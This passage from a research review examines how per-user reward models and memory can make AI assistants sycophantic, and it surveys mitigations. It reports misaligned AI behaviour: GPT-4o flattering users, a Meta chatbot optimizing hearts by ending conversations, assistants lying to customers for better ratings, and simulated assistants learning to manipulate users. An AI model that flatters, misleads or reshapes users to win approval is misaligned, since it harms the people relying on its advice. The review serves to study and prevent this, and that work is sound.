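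No study described here follows one person through the whole loop, in which their ratings update the reward, the reward changes the assistant, and the assistant changes the person who gives the next ratings. The five-day Google DeepMind trial did not train on each participant's approval. Kelley and Riedl cite a longer randomized trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), which concerned the psychological and social effects of chatbot use. Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring the last step of the loop, finding that flattered people were more willing to return. But participants stated that intention right after one conversation, and wanting to return is different from rating flattery more highly next time. People might come to expect agreement and mark down anything else, or they might tire of it once the advice had turned out badly.

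## Deployed assistants that learn from or remember their users

Unlike the controlled experiments, commercial assistants have users who return for months and rate answers without a researcher asking them to. Developers rarely publish how those ratings affect their products, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each have. All three pooled ratings from many users, so their evidence is about what users approve of in general and applies only indirectly to a reward model fitted to one person.

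### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

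OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

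For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.5 above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 above the correction. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the thumbs signal has two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. OpenAI has not published its weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how close they were to the point where flattery scores higher.

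The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The diagnosis is plausible, but we can't tell from the incident how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

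OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model because users had responded well.

Such A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. The company was therefore testing the model partly on the kind of approval it had trained the model to win, and such a test will tend to miss flattery that people enjoy. Per-user rewards would make this problem harder, because expert testers could try the one version of GPT-4o that everybody was about to get but could not try millions of personal versions.

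A shorter post from earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and instructions, but also to offer more personalization, arguing that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities and directly influence their conversations with real-time feedback.

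This is less contradictory than it sounds, because users who find flattery irritating could turn it down. Choosing a personality from a menu is like fitting a personal reward once and then freezing it. Real-time feedback is closer to a closed loop, and it would adapt to people who enjoy flattery as efficiently as to people who don't.

OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But as the formal models showed, a score that covers a longer period can also reward an assistant for changing what satisfies the user.

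### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

OpenAI gave no figures for how much the thumbs signal changed its model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed ones for Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold on an answer to leave a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

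Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers collected a million answers from real conversations, selected so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. The model's input was the answer, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, with no user profile.

The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

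Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), learned from expert annotators' comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Love reactions per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
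|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The uncertainty range is from under 1% to about 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. Both ranges are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may have sent many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

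The helpfulness score fell by 16%, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers attribute the losses largely to limited training effort, so putting more of it towards hearts leaves less for the other goals. A weight of 0.3 on hearts reduces helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%. OpenAI suspected this kind of dilution in its own case.

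Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks, but its answers did not get noticeably longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version that weighted hearts most heavily also said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye, then did the same after each further message.

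This happened because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made answers containing "bye" twice as likely as others to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with users returning, but training on them produced a chatbot that tended to end conversations. The test counted hearts but not return visits, so it doesn't show whether the two still correlated after training.

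Han and colleagues' trial shows that a reward model can predict approval accurately and still give a chatbot a habit that nobody wanted. The trial is not direct evidence of sycophancy, because they did not measure whether the chatbot agreed more with users' claims.

A per-user reward might have confined the farewells to people who like them, instead of spreading them to everyone as the pooled reward did. But hearts are far too rare to fit a separate reward for each user. At the average rate, somebody who sends ten messages a day would leave about four hearts a year. A developer would need a more plentiful signal, such as the follow-up messages that Jin and colleagues used, or would have to rely heavily on other people's hearts, which would again spread the farewells to users who don't like them.

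### Ratings of conversations that may have misled people

A heart doesn't show whether the answer misled the user who left it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a self-diagnosis without caveats, call a user's partner toxic, or write an emotional message for the user to send word for word. A language model rated how serious the potential for distortion was in each conversation.

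Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships or health than in requests for help with software.

The researchers examined about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate in all three categories, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

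The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Thumbs-up rates were well below the baseline where users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, or had adopted a value judgment and later disowned it, but above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs.

The definitions account for part of this contrast. A conversation counted as a distorted action or value judgment only if the user expressed regret and connected it to Claude's influence. A conversation could count as a distorted belief if the user merely sounded convinced, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes. Users who express regret are more likely to give a thumbs-down than users who say thank you, so the comparison doesn't show that bad advice about actions is generally less popular than false beliefs. It does confirm that ratings are a poor way to detect false beliefs, because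 people who have adopted one usually don't know that anything is wrong.

Other reasons for caution are that users choose which conversations to rate, that one rating covers the whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Conversations with potential for distortion might also be warmer or more personal than others, and users may have approved of that.

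Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to elicit the worrying behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers contained about as much of this behaviour as the unselected ones. The reward model therefore lacked the strong preference for the behaviour that users' ratings would suggest, but it also did little to reduce it.

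### What later feedback can fix

Because people who acted on Claude's words and regretted it gave low ratings, developers might do better to ask for feedback later, once advice has had time to go wrong. How well this works depends on how many people discover the problem and report it. Suppose 85% of users approve of a validating answer at first, while 80% approve of one that challenges them. If everyone who discovers that the validation misled them changes their rating, then validation falls behind as soon as 6% of those who liked it find out:

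1 − 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.06

That is encouraging, but few people re-rate an old conversation. If only one in ten of those who find out that the advice was bad does so, 59% have to find out. This could easily happen with a message that ended a friendship, since the sender will know within days. It is much less likely with a flattering but mistaken belief about why a colleague got promoted. Waiting therefore helps mainly when the user can see the consequences of bad advice and trace them to the assistant.

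Feedback given after the outcome is known can protect more people when it is pooled across users. If many people regret sending break-up messages that the assistant wrote, their ratings lower the shared reward for such messages, which protects users who haven't sent one yet. A per-user reward would fall only after that user regretted a message and connected the outcome with the assistant's advice.

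The Claude conversations also suggest that an assistant and a user can lead each other astray without per-user training. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, that potential grew as the conversation went on. Users typically sought confirmation, got it, and built on what Claude had confirmed, rarely checking it against anything else. The researchers analysed each conversation in isolation, so they could not see whether this pattern continued from one day to the next.

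They see dangers in personalization, but suggest that an assistant that remembered a user's values might be less likely to distort them. For example, it could compare a harsh message it was about to draft with what the user had said about wanting to repair the relationship. Whether that happens depends on what the assistant remembers and who decides what goes into its memory.

### Who writes the user's profile

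ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, called saved memories, and draw on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants had used their data-protection rights to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them.

The researchers searched the message just before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. ChatGPT had created the other 96% of the memories without being asked. The search would have missed requests with unusual wording, so users may have asked a little more often.

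In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) also found that more than 95% of memory entries appeared without a command from the user. They used data from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and allowed for misspellings and several languages.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the memories, and it classified 52% as containing psychological information, such as what the user wants, believes or fears. One memory records a fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. The researchers judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said.

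Even an accurate note about a user can mislead because of what it keeps. In a study of health information, Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. An assistant could presumably do the same with a few anxious messages sent before a job interview, recording anxiety as a lasting trait, and might then reassure the user about every later decision.

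The note about fear of failure also resembles the memory notes in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which identified the users who would reward validation. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT uses its notes to identify such users. But in most laboratory tests, models were less likely to correct a user when a relevant profile came right before the question, and ChatGPT writes most of the profile itself.

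Both studies examined individual saved notes, but OpenAI has since moved towards a more automatic system. Its June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past conversations and keeps revising a summary of the user. For instance, once a user's planned trip to Singapore is over, the process updates the summary to list it as a past trip. Users can read and correct the summary.

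OpenAI judges the system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. None of these criteria covers whether memory makes ChatGPT more agreeable or narrows its suggestions. Following preferences can easily narrow them, as one of OpenAI's own demonstrations shows. Without memory, ChatGPT plans a Singapore trip that includes a day in Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India, with meals at hawker centres. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife and photography and advises against a packed day of the usual sights.

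Most people would call the second plan better. It also includes an explanation of what was left out and why, so the traveller can object, which is much safer than silent omission. The same habit would be more troubling if the user had asked a political question and the summary recorded which side they were on.

### What OpenAI stores, and what it trains

ChatGPT's personalization for an individual user seems to consist of stored information and settings. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT uses the information that seems relevant when it answers. Users can delete or correct what it remembers, ask it not to mention something again, and in some cases mark a source as relevant or not.

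OpenAI describes training only as a way to improve its models in general. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. A separate help page says remembered information may also be used for training, under a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Neither page mentions a reward model or a set of weights fitted to one consumer.

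As of December 2026, OpenAI's public documents suggest that it stores memories separately for each user but trains models that all users share. They don't rule out small-scale training for individual users. For example, OpenAI could use each person's clicks to learn which memories to retrieve for them, and might not think this worth explaining on a help page. The documents also don't show what Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft do for individual consumers, so it would be premature to conclude that no large provider trains a reward model for each user.

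ChatGPT can still form a closed loop through memory, as Liang and colleagues' note-taking agent did. Custom instructions stay the same until the user edits them, but memory changes as the user talks with ChatGPT. This loop is weaker than retraining because it changes only the text the model works from and the user can inspect some of that text.

Shared training could strengthen the loop. If users rate answers that draw on the assistant's memories of them, a model trained on those ratings could learn to use memories to win approval, as the shared model did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the use of both memory and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI has not said whether the rated conversations drew on memories.

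## Ways to keep an independent judge in a personalized system

A developer can personalize an assistant without making its user the only judge of its answers. The developer can have other people judge some qualities of the answers, ask the user to judge again after the advice has had consequences, or keep the assistant from knowing whom it is answering. Each approach restores part of what a separate rater provides.

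### Limits on what may be personal

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing authority over an assistant into three tiers. In the first, the company that provides the model rules out output likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. In the second, that company, or another that builds an application on the model, may add restrictions and requirements. In the third, the user decides the rest. A user could choose a rude or sarcastic assistant, for example, but not a racist one.

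Flattery is legal, so under this scheme the companies decide whether to limit it. They could require an assistant to present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether to legalise cannabis. Kirk and colleagues leave open what principles should determine which restrictions belong in each tier.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper by Cristina Gârbacea that reports no experiments, suggests limiting what an assistant may personalize. The assistant may adapt its tone, length and format, because these mainly affect the user, but behaviour that affects other people must be the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged subjects fall in between and need safeguards. The paper also requires the same factual accuracy for everyone, although a false belief about why one missed a promotion mainly affects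 the person who holds it.

Both proposals can take the form of a reward with a part that the user's choices don't affect:

R_u(x, y) = c · r_shared(x, y) + r_u(x, y)

Here r_shared scores accuracy and safety based on other people's judgments, r_u scores tone, length and format based on the user's own choices, and c is a weight that the developer sets. This restores an outside judge for facts while leaving style to the user.

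However, r_u may also learn to reward agreement. In the two-feature example, the user's fitted weights were 0.4 for accuracy and 1.2 for agreement. Suppose that after fitting, the developer raises the accuracy weight to a minimum of c and leaves the other weight alone. An accurate challenge then scores c and an agreeable error scores 1.2, so the accurate challenge ranks higher once c exceeds 1.2. The table shows the share of answers that are agreeable errors after ideal training, if they start at 10%. A smaller β means stronger training.

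| Minimum weight on accuracy | Errors when β = 1 | Errors when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (stays at 0.4) | 20% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 45% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.6% |

Even with a minimum weight of 1.0, which is more than twice the weight the user's choices implied, strong training makes the errors more than four times as common.

A minimum weight on accuracy achieves nothing if the developer sets the accuracy weight first and then fits the agreement weight freely. This user picks the error 69% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means the agreement weight must exceed the accuracy weight by 0.8. With accuracy at 1.5, the fitted agreement weight becomes 2.3. A minimum on accuracy therefore needs a maximum on agreement. The design used by Lee and colleagues would supply one, because each user's weights sum to one. With two components, a minimum of 0.6 for accuracy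 leaves at most 0.4 for agreement. But the components in such designs have no labels, so the developer would first have to train one that measures accuracy. That may be hard, given how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistake.

Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

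λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and corrections. For the user in the example, λ is 0.8, and the errors stay at 10% however strong the training. For the average person, whose reward already puts the challenge 0.7 ahead, λ is zero. A developer who calculated one penalty from the population's average weights would therefore apply none, and this user would get no protection.

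The penalty also needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implicit agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

A developer could also set a limit on harm that no amount of user approval can override. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an existing method, Safe RLHF, that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trains the assistant to maximize the helpfulness score while limiting the harm score. The method doesn't guarantee that the trained assistant will stay within the limit, and it isn't personalized. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a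 shared safety model, but only as a direction for later work.

Safety may also need to be partly personalized. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on film and game recommendations, treats safety limits as specific to each user. A film that is harmless to most people could be a bad suggestion for someone who has lived through what it depicts.

### Ratings after the outcome

Users may judge advice better after seeing its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this delay into training. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their features. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television asks about the options, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

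In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot right after deciding what to buy, when they can only guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can make that guess more favorable by lying. With hindsight ratings, the customer rates the chatbot after a language model simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television they bought isn't 8K. The chatbot's claims can't change the television's features, so lying no longer raises its rating. The researchers argue mathematically that this works even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's answer doesn't influence the simulation.

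A large Llama model played the customers during training. The researchers then had 200 people use the resulting chatbots. They scored how well each customer did, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable option cost $400 would get 0.8.

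| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot.

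These are large improvements in a setting that suits the method. Participants shopped for products to meet requirements the researchers had assigned, the chatbot's replies were prewritten, and a product either met the requirement or didn't. Advice about a quarrel with a colleague can't be checked against a list of features, and a simulator would have only the user's account of the quarrel. The effect on general sycophancy was slight. On a separate benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

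When users rate advice after seeing how it turned out, the rating no longer depends on what the assistant promised, but it still comes from the same person. People who acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave those conversations low ratings, though someone whose tastes have shifted towards what the assistant supplies may feel no regret.

### Penalties on changing the user

A penalty on changes in the user's preferences addresses that problem directly. Carroll and other researchers proposed such penalties for recommender systems in 2022. In the notation of the formal models, one way to write the idea is

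total score = Σ_t [ R_θt(answer t) − λ d(θ_t, θ_t′) ]

where θ_t is the user's cognitive state at turn t, θ_t′ is the state they would have been in without the assistant's influence, and d measures the distance between the two. An outside rater comes to each answer unaffected by the earlier ones. The penalty tries to get the same benefit from a user who has read them all, by giving the assistant less reason to change that person.

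In the two-turn example, validating twice scores 1.6 and challenging twice scores 1.4, because the first validation changes how the user scores the second. If d is 1 for the changed user and 0 otherwise, challenging twice scores higher for any λ above 0.2. In longer conversations, the required penalty rises towards 0.3, the gain from each turn with the changed user.

In the reversed version of the example, the same penalty stops the assistant from teaching the user to value challenges. In practice, the developer also has to estimate the user's present state and the state they would have reached alone, and nobody can observe either one.

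### Keeping the profile out

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems may need to leave out a user's profile when a question calls for correction, but they did not test this. Without the profile, the assistant could still respond to clues in the message, but, like an outside rater, it would have no stored description of what the user likes to hear.

Removing false or irrelevant memories isn't enough. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models with only accurate, relevant memories. The models got 96.0% of answers right without the memories and 77.3% with them. Among the answers that had been right, 19.4% became wrong, always in the direction of the memory. These percentages match a test of 75 questions in which 14 answers changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

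Their example is a user who is a cardiologist. Knowing this should make an explanation of new treatment guidelines more technical, but it shouldn't affect which treatment the assistant recommends when the cardiologist prefers one and the evidence supports another. A system therefore has to control what a memory may influence, as well as whether the model receives it.

Ning and colleagues have the model generate hypothetical tasks in which each memory could mislead it, write an instruction about what the memory may affect in the current task, and check its answer against that instruction. They tested this on *PersistBench* (2026), which includes questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's stored beliefs. The failure rate fell from around 80% to between 51% and 59%, depending on the memory system. Another method, from *Beyond Similarity* (2026), uses a small network to filter each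 memory's content according to the question. It changed the failure rate by only a few points and sometimes raised it.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, intervene inside the model. A classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the user's history is distorting a factual answer. Above a threshold, the system subtracts the shift that the history caused. A milder version does the same but also makes small adjustments below the threshold, towards or away from the history. The researchers tested both on 1,000 questions, half of which required the user's history and half of which were purely factual. These are the results for a small Llama model with one type of profile:

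| | Factual questions right | Personal questions right |
|---|---|---|
| History always used | 17.2% | 47.2% |
| History removed above the threshold | 80.8% | 37.6% |
| Removed above it, adjusted below it | 75.2% | 46.4% |

The milder version gets most of the benefit with little downside. But the benchmark divides questions into personal and factual, and many real questions are both. If someone whose profile lists a blood thinner asks whether a headache matters, withholding the profile could be dangerous.

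Telling a model to be careful with memory has a larger drawback. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), this instruction improved results by up to 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but reduced the proper use of personal information by 13 to 21%. Ning and colleagues' method also reduced proper use in three of five memory systems when they ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A memory system could record the assistant's objections. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared users whose mistaken moral views the assistant had supported with users whose views it had criticised. With the memory system Zep, the later sycophancy rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism. With Mem0, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%. Zep seems to have stored the assistant's view along with the user's.

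None of these tests involved a per-user reward model. If training has adapted an assistant's weights to one person, hiding that person's profile won't undo the adaptation. The developer would also have to switch to default weights for such questions, which Li and colleagues' embedding design would allow.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also write principles for good answers and have a language model grade the assistant's answers against them. Somebody other than the user then decides what is good, and the assistant can't raise its grades by building rapport with the user over months. However, the principles may still reward answers that validate the user.

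Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this possibility. They started with 3,602 values derived from real conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately under each of the 40 rubrics, and under a neutral judge for comparison.

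| What the judge rewarded | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| The value | 39.88% |
| No particular value | 37.89% |
| The value's opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, training produced more inappropriate agreement when the judge rewarded the value than when it rewarded the opposite. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000, and the gap for supportiveness reached 5.98.

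The experiment shows that a judge who isn't the user can still reward validation. It doesn't show how often real principles do so, because the researchers looked for bad cases and used one small model. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The effect was also modest, and rewarding the opposite of kindly values removed only about one point of the agreement found under the neutral judge. Adding a judge may not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues found that their assistant learned to manipulate users despite a filter.

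One advantage of written principles over a person's choices is that others can read them. Anyone who saw the sentence about contentious corrections could object to it before training began.

### The case against an outside judge

Most of these safeguards let somebody other than the user decide what counts as a good answer. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few raters, mostly in the United States, set the standard for everyone. Hiring more raters wouldn't help people with unusual tastes, because a shared reward would still favour the majority. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Shared assistants may therefore already be narrowing opinion, though in a different way from an echo chamber.

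The objection is strongest when the advice is about the user's own life. Suppose a woman has decided, after ten years of thought, to leave a well-paid job and join a religious order. Most raters would find this unwise, so a shared reward model learns to favor advice that questions such plans. The assistant then brings up her pension every time she asks for help with her resignation letter, treating an unusual way of living as a mistake. Her own reward model would have learned from her irritation, but the developer has chosen not to train on it.

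She may also know more than the raters about herself and the life she is choosing. The company that sets the limits has its own interests. Kirk and colleagues make the strong assumption that companies will either act in good faith or face regulation.

Users can ask to be challenged. Gârbacea notes that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and an assistant can learn that preference like any other. This leaves the user in charge, but the people who would benefit most may never ask. A request can also conflict with what the same person wants later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Letting her cancel the instruction defeats its purpose, but enforcing it means overruling what she wants now.

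Another reply is that facts, unlike tastes, don't depend on who is asking. Correcting a customer about whether a television is 8K doesn't limit their right to choose. This is convincing for claims that anyone can check, but it helps little with personal advice, where the dispute is often about whether somebody behaved unfairly and the assistant has only the user's account. An answer can flatter the user by leaving things out, even if every sentence is accurate. Tone, which both proposals leave to the user, can also express a judgment, as when an assistant excuses a long deception by calling it "unconventional".

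Developers can also disclose the limits. Gârbacea wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and wants companies to document which behaviours adapt to the user and which don't. Users who dislike the limits could then choose another assistant. But disclosure doesn't make a limit right, and switching helps little if every large provider sets similar limits. If developers let users turn a limit off, people who enjoy flattery can do so.

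Narrowing the outside judge's job would answer part of the objection. The judge could reward an answer for mentioning an important consideration once, but not for pressing the point or reaching a particular verdict. The assistant would mention the woman's pension and then give her the letter. This would be harder to train than a general preference for challenging the user, because the judge would have to keep track of what the assistant had already told her.

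### Checks on one user's reward model

Kirk and colleagues expected personalized systems to be hard to oversee, because they keep changing and behave differently for each user. A reward model is easier to examine than a conversation, since an auditor can give it any two answers and compare the scores. The table lists checks an auditor could run and the closest existing test of each.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Closest test so far |
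|---|---|---|
| Score agreeing and correcting answers to the same false claim | Agreement has the higher average, or most of the highest scores | Shapira and colleagues, on public reward models |
| Reverse the opinion stated in the prompt | The reward favours whichever opinion the prompt states | Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed preferences in profiles, but tested assistants |
| Compare a warm correction with a cold endorsement | The endorsement wins | None known |
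| Reverse the labels on the user's past choices | The scores hardly change | *Using Context Is Not Enough*, on personalized reward models |
| Score the same answers with a shared model | The personal model favours agreement much more | Dong and colleagues, for safety and reasoning only |
| Ask the user in advance what a good answer needs | The reward ignores the list | Ma and colleagues, on general and personalized reward models |
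| Have someone else judge the answers that the reward selects | Only the reward model approves | Rezk and colleagues, on titles of scientific papers |
| Repeat the first check after every refit | The preference for agreement keeps growing | None known |

Reversing the opinion in the prompt helps to separate a user's taste from flattery. A user with firm conservative views may have a taste for conservative answers and reward them whatever opinion is in the prompt. But if the reward model favours conservative answers to conservative prompts and liberal answers to liberal ones, it has learned to favour agreement.

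The list written in advance gives the auditor a standard that the assistant's answers haven't influenced. Ma and colleagues found that a judge given the user's list picked the better answer 98 to 99% of the time. Models without any information about the user can reach about 75%, so a score of 75% is not evidence that a personal reward model has learned anything about its user.

A large number of users need not be an obstacle either. In designs where each person's reward is a weighted mix of shared components, an auditor can score a fixed set of answers on each component once. Checking another person's reward then only requires multiplying those scores by that person's few weights, so a developer could run the first check on every user after every refit.
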